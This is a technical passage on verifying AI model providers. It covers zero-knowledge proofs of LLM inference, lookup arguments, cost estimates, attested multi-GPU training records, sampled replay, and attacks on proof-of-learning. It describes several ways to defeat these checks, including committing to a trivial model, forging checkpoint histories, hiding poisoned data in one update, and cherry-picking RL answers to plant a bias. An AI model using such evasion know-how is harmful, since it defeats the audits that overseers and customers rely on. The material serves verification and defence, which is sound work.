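2. The verifier picks $x = 3$ and $y = 5$ at random. Since $\tilde C(3,5) = 166$, the two products on the right must add up to 166.
3. The provider sends the polynomial $g(k) = \tilde A(3,k)\,\tilde B(k,5) = 70 + 24k + 2k^2$. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166$.
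4. The verifier picks $k = 4$ at random and computes $g(4) = 198$.
5. The provider reveals $\tilde A(3,4) = 11$ and $\tilde B(4,5) = 18$, and proves that they match its commitments. Their product is 198, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the provider falsely claims that the last entry of $C$ is 51. Then $\tilde C(3,5)$ becomes 181, and to pass step 3 the provider has to send a false polynomial, such as $70 + 39k + 2k^2$. At $k = 4$ this gives 258 instead of 198, so the claim fails at step 5. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so a false claim passes only if the verifier happens to pick one of those points. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime or in an extension field. Sable's verifier picks from about $2^{124}$ values.

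For larger matrices, the protocol repeats steps 3 and 4 once for each binary digit of $k$, so a sum of 8,192 products takes 13 rounds. The provider then works backward through the model, turning a claim about each layer's output into a claim about its input, until it reaches the prompt. It also replaces the verifier's random choices with a hash of everything it has sent so far, so the verifier doesn't have to send any messages. The polynomial $g$ reveals some information about $A$ and $B$, so a zero-knowledge system has to mask it.

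Multiplying two $n$ by $n$ matrices in the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications, and proving the result with sum-check adds work that grows only as $n^2$. The prover spends most of its time committing to intermediate values and proving the nonlinear steps.

### Lookup tables for everything else

Sum-check handles addition and multiplication, but a language model also needs functions such as the exponential in *softmax*, which turns scores into proportions. The provider therefore uses a public table of inputs and outputs, and proves that every pair it used is in the table. Sable does this with a method called LogUp. If the provider looked up $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and entry $v$ of table $T$ was used $m(v)$ times, then

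$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{Z - a_i} = \sum_{v \in T} \frac{m(v)}{Z - v}.$$

The verifier tests this at a random $Z$. For a table containing 1, 2 and 4 and the lookups 2, 4 and 2, both sides equal $\tfrac{5}{12}$ at $Z = 10$. A lookup of 3 would add $\tfrac{1}{Z-3}$ to the left side, and no choice of counts could match it on the right. The system checks an input and output together by combining them into one number using a random multiplier.

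Because the arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$, a provider can hide a false value $a$ by looking it up $p$ times, which makes its contribution $p/(Z-a)$ equal to zero. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a proof for 16,384 tokens requires about 720 billion lookups, so Solberg splits them into 726 groups, each with fewer than $p$ lookups. Tables also grow exponentially with the length of the input. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes limiting this growth by cutting long inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits.

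Softmax is slow to prove because attention compares each token with every earlier one. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time for four models with one to two billion parameters each. All the sum-checks for the main matrix multiplications took 4 to 6 seconds.

### Why the proof covers a different model

These proofs work on integers, but servers normally run language models in floating point. The provider therefore has to convert the model to an integer-only version, with exact rules for every rounding, and prove that version instead. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original and with ordinary 8-bit floating point (FP8).

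| Version | Same top token as the original | Increase in perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 100% | 0% | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| FP8 | 95.5% | 0.7% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Provable integers | 86.3% | 8.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The integer model is still useful, but it picks a different top token about one time in seven. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for some of the numbers in attention would remove 37% of the perplexity gap. Solberg estimates that proofs would then take 1.3 times as long for 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long for 16,384.

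A provider therefore can't serve the original model and prove the integer one afterward. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Anthropic's researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with FlashProve's integer model, and no reply matched the integer model's top token at every position. FlashProve's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 7% to 9% of positions in ordinary text, so even a 100-token reply would rarely match throughout.

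The provider has to serve the integer model to its customers, and an auditor has to run its safety tests on the same model. But because integer sums don't depend on the order of addition, a verifier who has the weights could rerun the model on a different type of GPU and expect exactly the same answer.

### Results for language models

Early systems handled only small models or parts of large ones. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reached 13 billion parameters. *ZKTorch* (2025) describes a more general approach, a compiler that turns machine learning models into proofs and combines the proofs of their parts in parallel. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves every token of an answer. According to the paper, earlier work had proved a single token or components such as softmax.

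The table compares the newer systems. Its fifth column gives the prover's time per token per billion parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, the parameter count includes only the parameters used for each token.

| System and model | Tokens | Prover | Milliseconds per token per billion parameters | Proof size | Verifier time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | 803 s on an A100 | 30 | – | – |
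| DeepProve, GPT-2 (0.12B) | – | 174 tokens a minute | 2,800 | – | 1 to 3.7 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s on an RTX PRO 6000 | 0.69 | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | 253 s on an RTX PRO 6000 | 0.48 | 239 MiB | 27 s |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick (400B, about 16B per token) | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s on an H100 | 0.56 | 19 MB per request | 17 s on 24 threads |
| Attestable, Gemma 4 31B | 4 × 4,096 | 77 tokens a second on an H100 | 0.42 | 4 to 8 MiB | 0.2 to 0.6 s |

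The zkLLM timing comes from Solberg's comparison, and Solberg notes that newer hardware accounts for part of the improvement. For the smaller Llama-2-7B, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a 183 kB zkLLM proof that took 2.36 seconds to check. DeepProve reached 1,855 tokens a minute when several machines shared the work.

Progress in proving inference for large models has been fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second from a Llama model, more than 5,000 times faster than a system called VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

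The Attestable figures deserve less weight because the company calls them alpha results and doesn't name its proof system (noze, *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*), and hasn't published its code (Infobae). In an older company claim, Polyhedra (2025) reported about 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one CPU core, which shows how much GPUs help.

### The cost for the example service

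At Sable's best rate, and assuming that time grows in proportion to model size, proving one token of a 70-billion-parameter model takes

$$70 \times 0.48\ \text{ms} \approx 34\ \text{ms}.$$

Proving all 500 million tokens that the example service produces each day would take about 194 GPUs, in addition to the 8 that generate the answers. At Attestable's rate, it would take about 170. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Solberg uses, 194 GPUs cost about $11,600 a day, or 1.2 cents per answer. That could be acceptable for a medical or legal opinion, but it is about 24 times the cost of generating the answer at the same hourly price.

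Published slowdowns are higher. Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as its own integer serving program, and about 90 times as long as SGLang with FP8 for 4,096 tokens. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that proving took an average of 72 times the GPU time of vLLM, and 94 times at the heaviest load. These tests mostly compare proving with reading prompts, which a GPU does much faster per token than generating answers. The prover handles prompt and answer tokens the same way in one pass, so the ratio is lower for a service that mainly generates text.

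The estimate of 194 GPUs ignores prompts, as the example service does, but a real proof has to include them. With 1,500 prompt tokens per request, the proofs would need about four times as many GPUs. The estimate also uses batches, and anyone who checks a Sable proof for a batch has to see every prompt and answer in it. Without batches, at the rate of 0.69 milliseconds, the proofs would need 280 GPUs instead of 194.

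FlashProve produces a separate zero-knowledge proof for each request, but it handles only mixture-of-experts models and at most 1,024 tokens. A million requests a day would produce 19 TB of proofs, compared with 1 GB of receipts, and checking all the proofs would take about 240 CPU cores. The provider would also have to commit to its weights again about every 16 days, because one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

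### Proving training

A proof of training has to show that each update to the weights was correct and that the updates form an unbroken sequence. *zkDL* (2023) reports proving each update in under a second for an 8-layer network with 10 million parameters and 64 examples per update. If the developer proves every update separately, the total size of the proofs grows with the length of the run.

Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, avoids this growth with recursion. Each proof shows that the latest update was correct and that a valid proof exists for the previous update, so the verifier only needs the last proof. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), Kaizen was 43 times faster than general-purpose recursive schemes and used 224 times less memory. The models it handles are still much smaller than today's language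 models. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) gives VGG-11, an image classifier, as an example of a large model it can handle.

The zkLLMPoT paper extends proofs of training to language models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Proving a 512-token challenge took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, although some of the values behind these figures were interpolated rather than measured. By comparison, one training step for a large language model often covers millions of tokens.

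Suppose the example run trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 2.5 trillion tokens, roughly what 1,024 H100s could do in 30 days at 40% of peak speed. The table shows how long the same GPUs would need to prove the whole training run.

| Assumed proving rate | Milliseconds per token per billion parameters | Time on 1,024 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| zkDL, counting each example as one token | 1,560 | about 8,500 years |
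| zkLLMPoT, 13B model | 20 | about 106 years |
| Three times Sable's rate for inference | 1.44 | about 8 years |

The last row is a hypothetical best case in which someone could prove training as efficiently as Sable proves inference. The time is tripled because calculating the updates takes about twice as much work as running the model, and training requires both. Training also relies on very small changes to the weights, which can become zero when rounded to coarse integers, so a provable version of the run might produce a worse model.

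### Proving only a sample

Proofs become practical if the verifier requests them for only a random sample of answers. As with recomputation, the provider commits to all its answers before it learns which ones the verifier has chosen. If the verifier picks 1,000 of the example service's million daily answers, proving them takes less than 5 GPU-hours. Checking these proofs is as likely to expose a dishonest provider as recomputing the same number of answers. Unlike recomputation, it also works when the weights are secret, provided the proofs are zero-knowledge.

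The remaining overhead comes from serving. The provider can't know which answers the verifier will choose, so it has to run the integer model for every request. Solberg's serving program took 1.86 seconds to read a long prompt and generate 16 tokens, while SGLang with FP8 took a little over one second.

A system can also prove only a random sample of the computation behind an answer. *FlashProve-Next* describes a design that runs ordinary floating-point inference and proves randomly chosen blocks of it within a rounding tolerance. If a share $\sigma$ of the work is wrong, $k$ samples all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $k = 105$, that probability is $2^{-105}$, low enough to defeat a provider that makes $2^{64}$ attempts. The design takes 105 samples from each of three groups.

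By default, a provider could falsify almost half the work without being sure to fail. Detecting falsification of 10% of the work would take 6.6 times as many samples. The paper argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as using a smaller model, change nearly all of the work. It also describes a trick in which the provider sets the internal values for most of the prompt to zero partway through the model. By its estimate, this could save about 70% of the work of reading the prompt, with only about 4% counted as wrong. The paper excludes the trick as too exotic, which may be reasonable if the provider is a company that wants to cut costs, but not if it is a state that wants to cheat on an agreement.

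Other designs sample by layer. *Seal, Then Sample* covers models from GPT-2 to 70 billion parameters. It was written by employees of TrueOpen, which plans to deploy the protocol. *FlashProve-Next* reports that the protocol still relies on an integer model and that its prototype isn't zero-knowledge. *NanoZK* (2026) describes proofs of under 4 KB for each half of a layer, but its full-layer measurements only go up to a width of 128 values, compared with 8,192 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

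The option that requires the least computation leaves most of the inference unproved. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the model's intermediate values and reveals only those along chosen paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of the same model, and checking took 12 milliseconds. The customer receives about 3.4 MB of data, including some of the weights. If a provider changed only a few values, the chosen paths would usually miss them and the change would go undetected.

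### Proving a disputed step, or using a CVM

In Verde's dispute protocol, the provider could prove only the disputed operation instead of having the referee rerun it, so the referee would never see the weights. However, the protocol still needs a second party that can run the whole model, so this helps little when only one company has the weights.

A CVM could also do the nonlinear steps itself and leave the matrix multiplications to a GPU that nobody has to trust. *Maverick* (2026) describes a related arrangement, in which a client delegates matrix-vector multiplication to a server. A standard check makes this cheap. Suppose the GPU claims that $Wx = y$. The CVM picks a secret random vector $r$ in advance and computes $u = r^{\mathsf T}W$ once. For each new $x$, it accepts $y$ only if

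$$u \cdot x = r \cdot y.$$

For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, this takes 16,384 multiplications instead of 67 million. Even if the GPU, its driver and its firmware were all compromised, the CVM would almost certainly detect a wrong result.

The main obstacle is the number of exchanges between the CVM and the GPU. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs about four exchanges per layer, or 320 per decoding step, even when related multiplications are combined. The example service would have about 62 microseconds for each exchange, including the GPU's work and the CVM's nonlinear steps. The exact check also requires integers, and a customer would again have to trust the CPU's attestation key.

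### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that an answer came from the model behind a commitment, but someone still has to check that this is the right model. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment. Solberg warns that customers must not get the commitment, or the fingerprint of the lookup tables, from the server they are checking, because a provider that chooses the tables can change what the model computes. If the weights are secret, the provider could commit to a trivial model, as in the Hollow-LLM attack, unless an auditor has tested the committed version. A proof for one customer also doesn't show that other customers get the same model.

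The provider can choose which answers to prove, so proofs need the same numbered public log as receipts. It can also refuse requests until a customer's nonce produces a seed it likes. Solberg suggests counting refusals to detect this. Customers should check how much of each answer a proof covers. By default, FlashProve checks one token per request, although Ticong reports that checking every token didn't measurably change its speed. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut an answer short. Sable's proofs cover both, but the customer has to see the whole prompt, including any system prompt.

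A bug in a verifier could let it accept false claims. Anthropic's researchers verified FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and also used Lean to write a slow reference verifier. The fast C++ verifier agreed with the reference on every test proof, but Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Solberg added two range checks per layer because false arithmetic could otherwise have passed modulo $p$.

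Bugs in the prover are less dangerous for customers, because a sound verifier rejects a false proof whatever program produced it, but these bugs can expose the provider's weights. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how machine checking of a written proof revealed that one protocol hid its secrets slightly less perfectly than the company had claimed. Infobae reports that the time FlashProve takes to generate a proof could also leak information about the weights, a risk that the prototype doesn't address.

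A proof doesn't protect the customer's prompt from the provider, which has to read it to run the model. It also doesn't show which machine did the work or what else that machine was running. The provider could generate an answer on undeclared hardware and produce the proof later on another machine.

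## Attesting a distributed training job

Claim 5 is that certain weights came from certain data and a certain training procedure. In the example training run, it covers a month of work done jointly by 128 servers. Chantasantitam and colleagues attested training with PAL\*M, but only on one GPU. For a cluster, the verifier also needs to know which machines took part, what happened when one failed, and whether anyone altered the numbers the machines exchanged.

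As in the previous section, suppose the example run trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 2.5 trillion tokens. Suppose also that each weight update uses 4 million tokens. The run then makes 625,000 updates, about one every 4.1 seconds, or 434 in each 30-minute segment.

### One sum from many machines

Large runs usually use *data-parallel* training, in which several groups of GPUs each hold a copy of the model and process different examples. Each group computes a *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of the change to make to each weight. The groups then add up their gradients so that every copy makes the same update.

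*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains ring all-reduce, the usual method for combining gradients across GPUs. With three GPUs, each splits its gradient into three parts. The parts travel around the ring while each GPU adds its own numbers, and after two steps each GPU holds one fully summed part. Two more steps distribute the summed parts to all the GPUs. With $n$ GPUs, this takes $2(n-1)$ steps.

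One false gradient changes every copy of the model. If an unattested server joins a ring of 127 attested servers and contributes a false gradient, the 127 valid reports don't reveal that the summed gradient is wrong.

An attested coordinator, running in its own CVM, could control who joins:

1. It checks the evidence from every server and its GPUs.
2. It gives each approved server a key for this job's traffic, so that the servers ignore messages from anyone else.
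3. When a server fails, it replaces the keys and records the time.
4. It admits a repaired or substitute server only after a fresh attestation.

If a server failed every two days, the set of servers in the example run would change about 15 times. Checking the 128 servers only once, at the start, would miss all of these changes.

The evidence also has to tie together the parts of each server. Otherwise, an operator could pass attestation with one GPU and run the work on another. In a June 2026 talk description, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, list such substitution attacks, along with relay attacks, among the problems the industry still has to solve.

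### What multi-GPU attestation covers

NVIDIA's protection has grown from one GPU to a whole rack.

| Configuration | What one protected domain covers | Traffic between its GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Single-GPU mode on Hopper and Blackwell | 1 GPU | Not supported |
| Protected PCIe on Hopper | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Not encrypted |
| HGX B200 and B300 | Up to 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their interconnects | Encrypted |

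In Protected PCIe mode, the evidence covers the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs. In this mode, NVIDIA removed encryption from NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, to improve performance. Someone with physical access to the link might therefore read or change gradients without affecting any measurement. NVIDIA restored NVLink encryption for groups of up to eight Blackwell GPUs.

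A rack can contain more than one prover. In NVIDIA's GB200 racks, GPUs under separate operating systems can share memory over NVLink, so a verifier would need evidence from each system. For the newer Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises one security domain for all 72 GPUs. The example run would need 15 of these racks, which would be much easier to manage than 128 separate servers. The racks would still have to exchange gradients with each other.

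Links between servers are the weakest part of an attested training job. Clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. In August 2025, NVIDIA listed it as incompatible with confidential computing. Without it, gradients have to pass through the confidential virtual machine, where software can encrypt them before they reach the network.

NVIDIA claims in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* that its DOCA software provides end-to-end encryption for Vera Rubin at up to 800 gigabits a second. A designer should find out where this encryption starts and ends. If a separate network processor encrypts the data, the verifier has to trust that processor too, and the processor's evidence must be bound to the GPU's. Nertney and Gilson mention an NVIDIA solution for multi-node confidential computing, but a verifier shouldn't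 assume that a rack's attestation covers the network outside it.

The verifier should also check whom a product is meant to protect against. NVIDIA offers AI labs a mode in which the lab controls the whole host. This mode helps the lab protect its weights from the company that owns the building, but the lab's own software and administrators remain trusted, so it is little help to an auditor who suspects the lab.

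### The cost of encrypting gradients

Lee and colleagues found that, on four GPUs, encryption made each update take 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. The GPUs pass gradients around a ring, and at each step one GPU must encrypt and authenticate a message and the next must decrypt and check it. Training software also splits the gradients into many small pieces so that the GPUs can communicate while they compute, and each piece adds a fixed delay.

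Larger pieces reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to a factor of 3.03. At that rate, the example run would take three months instead of one. Encryption on newer GPUs is probably much faster, since NVIDIA measured throughput losses of at most 7.5% for inference on Blackwell Ultra. But training exchanges far more data between GPUs than inference does, so a designer should measure its slowdown separately.

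A system might avoid GPU attestation altogether. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design in which a protected CPU program keeps the model, optimizer state and random numbers, while an untrusted GPU computes gradients. The CPU program recomputes a random sample to catch false results. (The *optimizer state* is the extra data, such as running averages of past gradients, that determines the next update.)

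This would be hard to scale to the example run. Computing the gradient for one 4,096-token sequence takes about $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ operations, so a CPU that performs 5 trillion per second would need almost six minutes to check it. The GPUs would process about 80,000 other sequences in that time.

### A record for the example run

At the end of each segment, the coordinator could sign a record with these fields:

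| Field | Contents | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Previous record | Its hash | The operator removes or reorders segments |
| Members | Evidence from each server and GPU, with the times they joined and left | An unapproved machine contributes gradients |
| Software | Hashes of the disk image, GPU code and the plan that divides the model among GPUs | The operator changes the training code |
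| Settings | Learning rate, batch size and so on | Nobody can repeat the calculation |
| Data | The dataset's Merkle root and the examples used in each update, in order | The operator adds or skips examples |
| Random seeds | Starting values for every random choice | An honest replay gives a different result |
| State | Hashes of the weights and optimizer state at the start and end | The operator edits the weights between segments |
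| Interruptions | Failures, repeated work and skipped examples | The operator hides unwanted results |

Let $m_i$ be the members in segment $i$, $p_i$ the software, settings, seeds and interruptions, $d_i$ the data, and $s_i$ the hash of the state at the end. The hash of the record is

$$r_i = H(r_{i-1} \,\|\, m_i \,\|\, p_i \,\|\, d_i \,\|\, s_{i-1} \,\|\, s_i).$$

The hash $s_i$ ends one segment and begins the next, so no change between segments can go unrecorded. Publishing each $r_i$ in a transparency log also stops the operator from preparing two histories and choosing between them later.

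The data field is the largest. The run uses about 610 million sequences of 4,096 tokens, so a list that identifies each sequence with 8 bytes takes about 5 GB. If the seed determines the order, the operator can store the seed instead.

Hashing the state is fast if every GPU hashes its own share. A common training setup uses 16 bytes per parameter, so the full state takes 1.12 TB, or 1.1 GB per GPU. Hashing each share would take about 4 milliseconds at the speed estimated earlier for SHA-256 on an A100. The coordinator then combines the 1,024 hashes into one Merkle root.

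The checkpoints themselves are much harder to keep. All 1,440 would take 1.6 PB.

*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to delete most training checkpoints. At the end of each *epoch*, or pass through the data, the developer publishes a Merkle root of that epoch's checkpoints. A random number generated after publication determines which segments will be checked. The developer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest.

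Training a large language model often uses most of the data only once, so an epoch could last the whole run. The example run could do this daily instead. The operator would then need to keep at most one day's 48 checkpoints, or about 54 TB, plus any selected segments that the verifier hadn't yet replayed. But nobody could replay a deleted segment if new suspicions arose later.

When a server fails, the job normally restarts from its last checkpoint and repeats the lost work. A dishonest operator could run a segment several times, keep the result it prefers and report the other attempts as failures. The record should therefore include abandoned attempts. The operator should also commit to the code and data before a public random number sets the run's seeds.

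With 15 failures and an average loss of 15 minutes per failure, the example run would repeat about 3,800 GPU-hours of work, or 0.5% of the total. A claim to have lost 10% would need an explanation.

### Replaying a sample of segments

The record shows what the operator claims to have done. If the verifier doesn't trust the hardware behind the claim, it can restore the checkpoint at the start of a segment, repeat that segment's 434 updates and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

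As with inference, the operator must commit to everything before the verifier chooses a sample. Because a run has only 1,440 segments and the verifier never replays one twice, the chance of missing all $b$ false segments in a sample of $n$ is

$$\frac{\binom{1440-b}{n}}{\binom{1440}{n}}.$$

| Segments replayed | GPU-hours | Chance of finding at least one of 14 false segments | Chance of finding a single false segment |
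|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51,200 | 64% | 7% |
| 280 | 143,360 | 95% | 19% |
| 720 | 368,640 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The verifier therefore needs about a fifth of the original computing power to have a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 1% of the run. It would need about 200 GPUs running all month to keep up with the training.

Secrecy is another obstacle. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which applies this idea to rules on large training runs, points out that developers are unlikely to reveal their data, weights and settings. The replay would therefore have to run somewhere both sides trust, such as a CVM cluster that neither side can tamper with alone.

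### Attacks on proof-of-learning

Segment replay began as a way to settle who owns a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that a developer keep its checkpoints, data order and settings, which a thief who copied only the final weights wouldn't have.

The verifier checks that the starting weights are plausible random values. If training began from another model, it asks for that model's training history too. It then measures the distance between successive checkpoints and replays the training that produced the $Q$ largest changes in each epoch. It accepts a replay if the resulting weights lie within a distance $\delta$ of the recorded ones.

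*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) examines the assumptions behind these rules. The threshold $\delta$ must be larger than the error in an honest replay but much smaller than the distance between the results of two separate training runs. Checking only some updates makes verification less accurate.

A fixed threshold lets a thief fake a training history for stolen weights. Suppose the threshold is $\delta = 0.1$ and the stolen weights are 50 away from a random starting point. The thief invents 1,000 checkpoints along a straight line between the two, each 0.05 from the next, and claims to have used a tiny learning rate. A replay from any checkpoint moves the weights by perhaps 0.01, so it ends at most 0.06 from the next checkpoint and passes.

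SciCheck's comparison would catch this, because it measures the error relative to the distance the weights moved:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert W_{\text{replayed}} - W_{\text{recorded}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{recorded}} - W_{\text{start}} \rVert}.$$

In the example, the replay misses by at least 0.04 when the recorded movement was only 0.05, an error of at least 80%.

The rule for choosing updates is also easy to exploit. A thief can make $Q$ large, genuine updates in each epoch and invent all the smaller ones. Choosing updates at random after the commitment removes this advantage.

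A third approach is to alter the training examples slightly until a genuine update leads from one invented checkpoint to the next. Committing to the dataset before training makes this much harder. But a thief who writes the whole history afterward can still choose both the data and the checkpoints, so each record needs an independent timestamp.

Proof-of-training-data, proposed in 2023 by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, is meant to avoid most replays. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) explains that a language model temporarily fits recent examples unusually well, so its checkpoints contain traces of the order in which it saw the data. A verifier can test for these traces with little computation. But the traces show only that the model saw the declared data, and Liu and Sharma found that the method couldn't reliably detect additional data.

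### Why honest replays differ

Floating-point rounding affects both inference and training, but in training each update starts from the result of the last, so small differences can grow. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* notes that repeating the same updates gives results that gradually diverge because of hardware-level noise.

Training adds several causes of its own:

- The order in which GPUs add their gradients depends on how many there are and how they are connected. Losing one server can change the sum.
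- Some GPU kernels let many threads add to the same gradient in whatever order they finish.
- Many training programs use *dropout*, which ignores randomly chosen parts of the network, and each GPU needs the right random numbers at the right time.
- Parallel data loaders may deliver examples in a different order after a restart.

The record can specify the seeds, data order and communication plan. A verifier with 64 GPUs could then repeat the work of all 1,024 GPUs in turn, adding the gradients in the original order. Each segment would take 8 hours to recompute.

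One option is to accept small differences. *OVIG* (2026) describes a system in which a committee replays intervals of a run on its own devices, using the same data, seeds and settings. If the training changes only some of a model's weights, the committee also checks that the others haven't changed. An attacker might still hide a small, deliberate change within any such tolerance.

Optimistic verifiable training, proposed in 2024 by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, aims to make different types of GPU produce identical results. The developer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds the intermediate results, which removes most small differences. A small difference can still matter near a rounding boundary, where 0.2499 rounds to 0.2 but 0.2501 rounds to 0.3. The developer records which way it rounded such values so that an auditor can round them the same way. If the final results still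 differ, the developer and auditor compare hashes to find the first disagreement, much as in Verde.

Exact repetition slows the whole run, including the parts that nobody replays. Each 1% of slowdown adds about 7,400 GPU-hours to the example run, as much as replaying 14 segments takes. If training slowed by the 58% that Arun and colleagues measured for inference on a 1-billion-parameter model, the run would need about 428,000 extra GPU-hours, three times as many as replaying 280 segments takes. Exact repetition is worthwhile for a long run only if the slowdown is small, or if a tolerance would let through changes that the verifier cares about.

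### Checking single updates

Replaying single updates instead of whole segments would take much less compute. If 1% of all updates are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false update. Replaying 300 updates takes about 350 GPU-hours, compared with 143,360 for 280 segments. But the verifier needs the exact state before each sampled update, and storing a checkpoint for each of the 625,000 updates is impractical.

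Liu and Sharma solve this by checking during training. For every update, their system records:

1. fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before the update;
2. hashes of the data;
3. fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state afterward.

The fingerprints at the end of one update must match those at the start of the next. The system briefly keeps a copy of the earlier state and, once it has the result, decides at random whether to repeat the update.

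For speed, the weight fingerprint multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with far fewer columns, then hashes the product. If a row of three weights is multiplied by the column $(1, 2, 2)/3$, changing any one weight changes the product, but adding 2 to the first weight and subtracting 1 from the second leaves it the same, because $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 0$. With $l$ suitable columns, an attacker who alters a row has to change more than $l$ of its weights to leave the fingerprint unchanged.

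The researchers tried to train such a change into a 100-million-parameter model. The fingerprint detected every modified model they report. It detected even the changes they restricted to directions it shouldn't register, probably because of rounding.

The tested models had 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Checking 1% of updates increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11% for the 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs. A 19% slowdown would add about 140,000 GPU-hours to the example run, roughly the compute needed to replay 280 segments, but would allow 6,250 separate checks.

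These checks run on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma protect the checker by obfuscating its code, and assume the developer can't copy or imitate it. That may be enough for a public leaderboard of research models, one of their uses, but a state could spend months reverse-engineering the code. Running the checker in a CVM would replace this assumption with trust in the hardware.

### Reinforcement learning

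In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a grader scores them, and the trainer changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the training data doesn't exist when the run starts, so the developer can't commit to it in advance.

The record for each update should contain the prompts, the answers, the scores and the hash of the weights that generated each answer. Those weights may be several updates old, because many systems generate answers and train at the same time.

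A verifier can check the recorded answers in one pass, as *INTELLECT-2* did with TOPLOC fingerprints, instead of generating them again. It can then replay the update using those answers. LMSYS worked on repeatable generation in SGLang partly so that developers could reproduce reinforcement learning runs.

A developer can select answers to bias a model even when every fingerprint is valid. Suppose a model praises a company in 5% of its answers. A developer could generate 100 answers, train on the 5 or so that praise the company and discard the rest. Every answer would be genuine, so the record also has to include the discarded answers and the rule for choosing which answers to keep.

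The scores are also hard to verify. An auditor can rerun a program that tests code if the record identifies the program's exact version. If a person gave the score, the auditor can't rerun the scoring, and a signature shows only who gave it.

### TrainCheck and TrainVerify

Engineers have built tools to find mistakes in training software, and a verifier could use some of their results.

TrainCheck, released in 2025, learns rules from healthy training runs and checks them during new ones. One useful rule is that copies of the same weights on different GPUs should stay equal. If a bug stops one server from applying an update, the copies diverge, even though the model may still appear to improve.

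In an attested run, a signed TrainCheck log would be evidence that no known rule was broken. It could also reveal a faulty or compromised server whose weights differed from those on the other servers. But training on poisoned data satisfies the same rules as ordinary training, so the log is weak evidence about what the model learned. The checker also has to be part of the measured software, or a dishonest operator could change its results.

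TrainVerify, also from 2025, checks before training starts whether a plan for dividing a model among many GPUs is mathematically equivalent to the original model on one device. This could help a verifier who wants to replay the work of 1,024 GPUs on 64, because it shows that both plans describe the same training procedure. It treats numbers as exact, so it doesn't cover rounding error, and it doesn't show that the GPUs followed the plan. The software hash and the replay have to cover both.

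### What can escape the record

Checking a random sample of updates works badly against rare changes. Liu and Sharma spread their test attacks evenly across each run, which gives the checker many chances to find them. They also cite Souly and colleagues, who found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of malicious samples. One update in the example run covers almost 1,000 sequences, which could include hundreds of poisoned ones. If a developer put all the poisoned sequences in one update without declaring them, a check of 1% of updates would miss them 99% of the time, compared with 8% if they were spread over 250 updates. The model might forget what it learned from a single update, but a verifier shouldn't rely on that.

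If the developer includes poisoned data in the declared training set, every check still passes, because the hashes are correct and the replay gives the recorded weights. Liu and Sharma's system lets a verifier check whether the run used a particular piece of text, which helps find copied test questions. It wouldn't find a paraphrase, or a backdoor whose trigger the verifier doesn't know.

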